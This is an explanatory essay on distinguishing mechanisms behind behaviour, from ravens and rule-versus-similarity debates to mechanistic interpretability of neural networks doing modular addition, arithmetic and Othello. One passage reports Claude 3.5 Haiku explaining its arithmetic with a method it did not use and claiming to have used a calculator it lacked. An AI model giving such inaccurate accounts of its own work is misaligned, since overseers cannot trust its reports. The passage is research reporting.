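Ravens protect their food by hiding it faster, hiding it behind obstacles, waiting until competitors have left, or keeping away from food they have already hidden. Suppose that each of four cues can trigger all four responses. If the raven has a separate rule for each combination of cue and response, it needs 4 × 4 = 16 links. If the cues all feed into one variable, "another raven can see this", and that variable triggers the responses, it needs only 4 + 4 = 8.

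Evidence can favour the variable because it permits fewer patterns of behaviour. Having fewer links is not in itself a reason to believe in it, any more than simplicity is in arguments about Morgan's canon. If each of the 16 links can be present or absent independently, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns. The variable allows only 226 of them, because every cue that has any effect must trigger the same set of responses. Behaviour that fits one of these 226 patterns therefore supports the variable, just as a result that fits both a precise hypothesis and a flexible one favours the precise one. This advantage shrinks if there is an independent reason to expect all 16 links, such as long experience with every combination.

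New cues provide a better test. If a raven has a single variable for whether another raven can see, one new link from a fifth cue to that variable should be enough for the cue to affect all four responses. A raven with separate rules would have to learn four new links. The peephole experiment comes close to testing this, because the ravens had used the peephole only for spying, yet an open one changed both how fast they hid food and how often they returned to it. Counting links could not have distinguished the two explanations here, because two cues (the window and the peephole) and two responses give four links with or without the variable.

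The variable could represent "food is not safe here" rather than seeing, and it would still connect the same cues to the same responses. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by using a competitor that can see the food but that the raven knows can never reach it. The variable could also represent an open line of sight, as Povinelli and other critics of mindreading claims would expect, but they would then be defending a single hidden variable rather than a list of cue rules. Whatever the variable represented, the ravens did not use it very precisely. As a group, they showed no significant preference for hiding food where nobody at the open peephole could have seen it.

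In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016) see the raven study as raising the further question of whether animals simulate other minds or theorise about them. A raven that simulates would use its own experience at the peephole to model the other bird's experience, without needing a general theory of seeing.

### Are rules and similarity different hypotheses?

Psychologists who study people often contrast rules with similarity. You might classify an unfamiliar animal by applying a rule, or by noticing how much it resembles animals you remember. Hahn and Chater ask whether these are two distinct hypotheses, since either can be restated as the other. A rule becomes a measure of similarity if two items count as perfectly similar when the rule gives the same answer for both, and as completely dissimilar when it doesn't. Any procedure for measuring similarity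 can also be written as a rule.

They answer that rules and similarity differ in how the system compares a new item with what it has stored. A rule requires a strict match to something more abstract than the item. If the rule is that furry things that bark are dogs, an animal either meets the condition or doesn't, whatever its size and colour. Similarity allows a partial match to something as detailed as the item, such as a particular dog you remember. The artificial measure of similarity doesn't qualify because it allows no partial matches. In either case, the system must also store the rule or the examples and use them. The planets move in accordance with Newton's laws but don't store or use them, so they are not following rules in this sense.

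This distinction differs from the one between a rule and a perceptual cue. A bee that strictly applied "choose the card with more edge" would be following a rule by Hahn and Chater's definition, even though edge length is a perceptual cue.

Similarity can also explain successful transfer. If a budgerigar remembers a training string as "one sound, a different sound, the first sound again", a string of entirely new sounds can closely resemble that memory. Hahn and Chater conclude from such cases that transfer is evidence for abstract representations but does not show whether the system uses them as rules or compares them by similarity.

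Others have tried to merge rules and similarity. *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005) treats a rule as the extreme case of similarity in which only one or a few features count. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, replied that this defines rules by what used to be evidence for them. Tenenbaum regards both as special cases of Bayesian learning, but allows that the distinction may still help to describe how a mind approximates the full Bayesian calculation.

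Rules and similarity are hard to tell apart as broad classes because their predictions depend almost entirely on which rule or measure of similarity is meant. Specific versions can make different predictions. Suppose people learn to press a button for longer the larger a shape is, and then see a shape larger than any in training. If they copied their response to the most similar shape they remembered, they would press for as long as they did for the largest training shape. In fact, they press for longer. This is strong evidence against similarity to remembered examples, but it does not establish a rule, because a very simple neural network can also produce a longer press for the larger shape.

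### Which ties another test could break

In many cases, behaviour leaves the mechanism open only until someone finds the right test. In *Differing views*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2016) had chimpanzees compete over two food sticks of equal size, one of which looked bigger to the competitor. The chimpanzees seemed to take the competitor's mistaken view into account. But a control showed that they preferred one of the sticks themselves, so they might have assumed that the competitor shared this preference. In a follow-up where they had no such preference, they also chose at random when competing.

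Other competing mechanisms produce the same choices in every case. Hahn and Chater give the example of an invented category of animals, called builders, that have at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. One system might apply this condition as a rule. Another might compare each animal with an ideal builder and accept any that is similar enough. A simple network might add up the features and compare the total with a threshold. All three can give the same answers for all eight combinations of features, so no sorting test would distinguish them.

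Systems that make the same choices can still differ in how they learn, how easily they change and what mistakes they make. Someone who misremembers the rule "at least two of three features" as "all three features" will wrongly reject every animal with exactly two. Someone who compares animals with remembered examples and forgets one example should make mistakes mainly on animals like it. Timing can also help distinguish mechanisms, as it did with the adults who touched shapes in a nested order that either a stack or a queue could have produced.

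The dispute about seeing is harder to classify, because critics rarely say how a chimpanzee that understood seeing would behave differently from one that tracked lines of sight through screens and mirrors. Unless they can name a difference, it is unclear what they are denying. Kano and colleagues do name one for beliefs. An animal might track where others last encountered an object without understanding beliefs as such. It could then pass tests about an object's location but should fail when somebody mistakes one object for another.

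No behavioural test can separate two systems that give the same answers, make the same mistakes, take the same time and learn in the same way. For example, one program might add any two numbers below 1,000 while another looks up the answer in a table, with pauses built in so that both take equally long. Nobody could tell them apart from their answers, but anyone who read the code would see the difference.

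## Looking inside neural networks

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read its code, but this explains little because the code is mostly weights, often billions of them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use these weights and the activity they produce to work out how a network reaches its answers.

### Reading a state and changing it

In *decoding*, researchers record a network's *activations*, the outputs of its units, and try to read information from them. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input. If a probe can predict the sum of two numbers, even for pairs it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the sum.

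But the network may not use the information a probe finds. If the network's activations hold two numbers separately, a powerful enough probe can learn to add them even if the network doesn't. Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the network's answers.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to *intervene* by changing something inside it and checking whether its answers change as their explanation predicts. In *ablation*, they remove a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. In *patching*, they replace a part's activity with the activity it had on a different input. Ablation can show that a part matters, and patching can also test what the part represents, because researchers have to predict which wrong answer the network will give.

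*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. The paper's example is a harder version of the same–different task, in which a network receives two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. Suppose one state represents whether the items in the second pair match. If researchers set that state to "match" when the items differ, the network should wrongly give the answer that would be correct if they matched.

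Geiger's group found such states in a trained network, but the states did not correspond to individual units. If you plot the activity of two units against each other, such a state may lie along a diagonal rather than along either axis, so the researchers had to rotate the axes to find it.

### A network that adds by rotation

The best-understood case is a small network that adds numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Machine-learning researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

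Nanda and colleagues found that the fully trained network treats numbers as angles, as a clock does with twelve numbers. Ten o'clock is at 300°, and three hours is a turn of 90°. Together they make 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, so the hand points to one o'clock.

The network stores each number a as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers by the standard trigonometric identities

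cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct sum gets the highest score. With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

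Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights and activations, but their interventions are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the network's error considerably. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the error by 70%, so the rest of the computation was slightly harmful. Removing only the part of the units' activity that carries the five frequencies made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. The stored numbers also contained a sixth frequency, which the later parts of the network hardly used. A researcher could have found it with a probe and concluded that it mattered.

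The same tools revealed a change of mechanism that was not visible in the network's answers. The network spent its first 1,400 passes memorising the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, its error barely changed on either the training pairs or the others. But removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was gradually replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. Its answers on the other pairs improved only afterwards, when the calculation was in place and a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights was removing what remained of the memorised answers.

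### A different algorithm with the same answers

Similar networks trained on the same problem can find different solutions, as the 100 training runs of BERT showed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to adjust how much each part of its input contributes. Attention makes it easy to multiply two stored values, as the identities above require. The researchers named the method that uses those identities the Clock.

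A network with its attention fixed also placed the numbers on a circle, but it then took the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all give 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8. So to find the sum, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza.

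The Pizza has a weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the first factor is close to zero for numbers that are nearly opposite. With 59 numbers it can fall to about 0.03. The network got round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that was opposite on one circle was closer together on another. It answered 32.8% of problems correctly with one circle and all of them with its full set.

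Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, but their scores differed. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Anyone who could see the scores could detect this difference without examining the network's internals, much as response times can distinguish two people who give the same answers.

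Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock rather than the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Some networks may combine the two. About two thirds of the one-layer networks did not arrange their numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left those largely unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract description of how networks do modular addition. So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

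A network can also seem to have no neat algorithm because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabelled each number by its exponent when written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, the network turned out to be using a few frequencies, much like a network that adds.

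### How larger models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models, including two versions of Llama 3. To find which parts of a model affected its answer, they gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part at a time with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. When they kept the parts that mattered and replaced the activity of all the others with an average, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

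Within these parts, about 200 units per layer in the later layers were enough. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units to simple patterns, or *heuristics*. For example, one unit was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even.

Heuristics like these can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68. One heuristic narrows the answer to 150–179, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two together leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer. In the real models, the heuristics add to the scores of many candidates, and the candidate with the highest total becomes the answer.

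When the researchers silenced the units for one heuristic, accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Silencing units from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of units from heuristics that did not apply. In one model, silencing 25 units per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

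These experiments show that the units matter where their heuristics apply, but they are weaker evidence that the model lacks an algorithm. The researchers chose the patterns to look for and counted a unit as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. Someone who catalogued the units of Nanda's network one at a time might also report a bag of heuristics, since a unit with frequency 14 responds to numbers about eight apart. That network's method is an algorithm because of the way the units work together.

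*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that larger models also add with angles. It mentions earlier evidence that they represent numbers on a circle with ten positions, though few interventions had tested this. Such a circle would give the last digit of a sum, so the models could be combining trigonometry with heuristics.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, reports this kind of division of labour in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. A blogger's review of the study describes a component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method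 of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

A model can describe a correct way to do arithmetic that isn't the way it got its answer. Sometimes the steps it writes do match its computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found that it did use the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers' own account is also incomplete. In another part of the study, they had to push internal states far beyond their normal values to change what Claude did, so they inferred that they had found only part of the mechanism.

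### A board inside a game-playing network

Othello-GPT is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, a player flips the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own, so a single move can change many squares. The network received only the names of the squares played, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict legal moves.

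Probes could nevertheless read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Li and colleagues then changed the activations to represent a different disc on one square, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that it used an internal representation of the board. Geiger and colleagues cite the study as a case where linear probes, the simplest kind, could not read the information. But they also point to later work in which linear probes succeeded once the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black and white.

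In a 2024 investigation cited by Nikankin and colleagues, researchers found that the network relies on many heuristics, each covering a small part of the board. An invented example is "if black has just played A4, B4 is occupied and C4 is black, then B4 is now black". A person would instead apply one rule about trapped discs to every line on the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also had a general procedure like this.

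The two findings are compatible, because one concerns what the network represents and the other how it computes that representation. One could test for a general procedure by rotating whole games by 180 degrees, which turns every legal game into another legal game. A network that applied one rule everywhere should do about equally well on a position and its rotated copy, whereas a network with separate local rules could have a good rule for one corner and a poor one for the opposite corner.

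### When heuristics add up to a rule

No single heuristic in these networks could reliably guide a response on its own, as a perceptual cue such as edge length can, but together the heuristics may give the right answer to every problem in some range. Whether to call this a rule depends on whether one is asking about the problem a system solves or the algorithm it uses, a distinction Ku and colleagues take from the neuroscientist David Marr. A model can solve addition up to 1,000, in Marr's sense, without using any method taught in school.

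A description of a method needs to state the range over which it works, because every method has one. Nanda's network calculates, but only with the 113 numbers whose angles it has learned. Another method is to estimate the size of a sum and combine the estimate with the last digit. This gives the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If a model estimates 36 + 59 as 92 and computes a last digit of 5, then 95 is the only candidate close enough. If the estimates are always within 2% of the true sum, the method never fails for sums below 250, but it can fail for larger ones.

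Mistakes beyond this range would help identify the method, as the table shows. The table assumes that the model answers without writing out steps or using a tool.

| Method | Where it is exact | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Pairs seen in training | Fails on new pairs, however small the numbers |
| Estimate plus last digit | Sums small enough for a good estimate | Exactly ten too high or too low, with or without a carry |
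| Schoolbook columns | Numbers of any length, apart from slips | Ten, 100 or 1,000 too low where someone forgets a carry |
| Angles on a circle | The numbers it has learned to place | May confuse numbers that are far apart in size |

An answer of 85 to 36 + 59 would therefore fit both a forgotten carry and a poor estimate. An answer of 105 would favour the poor estimate, as would an answer of 76 to 32 + 54, which involves no carry. Longer numbers would also help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who slips on 1% of columns still gets about 90% of ten-digit sums right, whereas even a very good estimate leaves a huge number of possible answers with the correct last digit.

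Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristics applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's score by less. That fits a system in which heuristics add to the scores of answers and sometimes add too little to the correct one, although a noisy algorithm could also give the correct answer a low score. Comparing the model's wrong answers with the table would be more informative.

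### Several explanations for one small network

More than one explanation of a network can pass every intervention test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough to search almost exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same results through different intermediate steps.

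Méloux and colleagues first found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. The units of each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in 536 ways on average, or about 45,500 ways across all the circuits. The researchers then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass all the patching tests. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

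Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions.

Some of this variety is harmless, because a network may compute the same thing twice, and then both circuits exist. But two accounts that assign different steps to the same units conflict. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so there are few cases in which a wrong interpretation could fail. The account of modular addition has to fit 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nobody has shown that no other account fits them, but there are many more cases in which a wrong one could fail.

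Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem, since Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. They also consider accepting several explanations, provided each lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. This is reasonable if the goal is to correct a network's mistakes, but it does not help determine which of two sets of steps the network follows.

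### Translations that do the calculating

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers have to translate between its activations and the algorithm's variables. The rotation that Geiger's group used is a simple translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, including that every input leaves the network in a different internal state.

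Because such a state is unique to its input, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from it, calculate what the algorithm would do, and put the network into a state that produces that output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, but the translation is doing the calculation, like the probe that learns to add.

Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible translations, its predictions matched the results of patching perfectly, even in untrained models with random weights. With linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

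Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much. In their view, a good explanation also predicts what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do that. They cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

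Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not guarantee success on new inputs. However, the perfect scores for untrained models came from examples held back from the search for a translation. These were the same kind of examples as those used in the search, so they were no better a safeguard than the held-back pictures of stars and moons.

Allowing only linear translations helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of these also produce false pathways by linking features that have no causal connection in the network. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter limits also have a drawback, because rotations, the simplest translations, missed meaningful states in tasks that needed a more flexible translation.

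*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards: using separate parts of the network for separate variables, checking that the parts left out have no influence, and changing several variables at once. It says these reduce the problem without eliminating it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under intervention does not by itself show where in the network a variable is.

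Researchers can also repeat the search on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the fit is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. A fit is also stronger evidence when the translation has less freedom. After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues fitted only five numbers to about 1.4 million scores, and their formula accounted for 95% of the variation. A translation with thousands of adjustable weights could have fitted many other algorithms, so its fit would be weaker evidence, as it is for a vague appeal to "some association or other".
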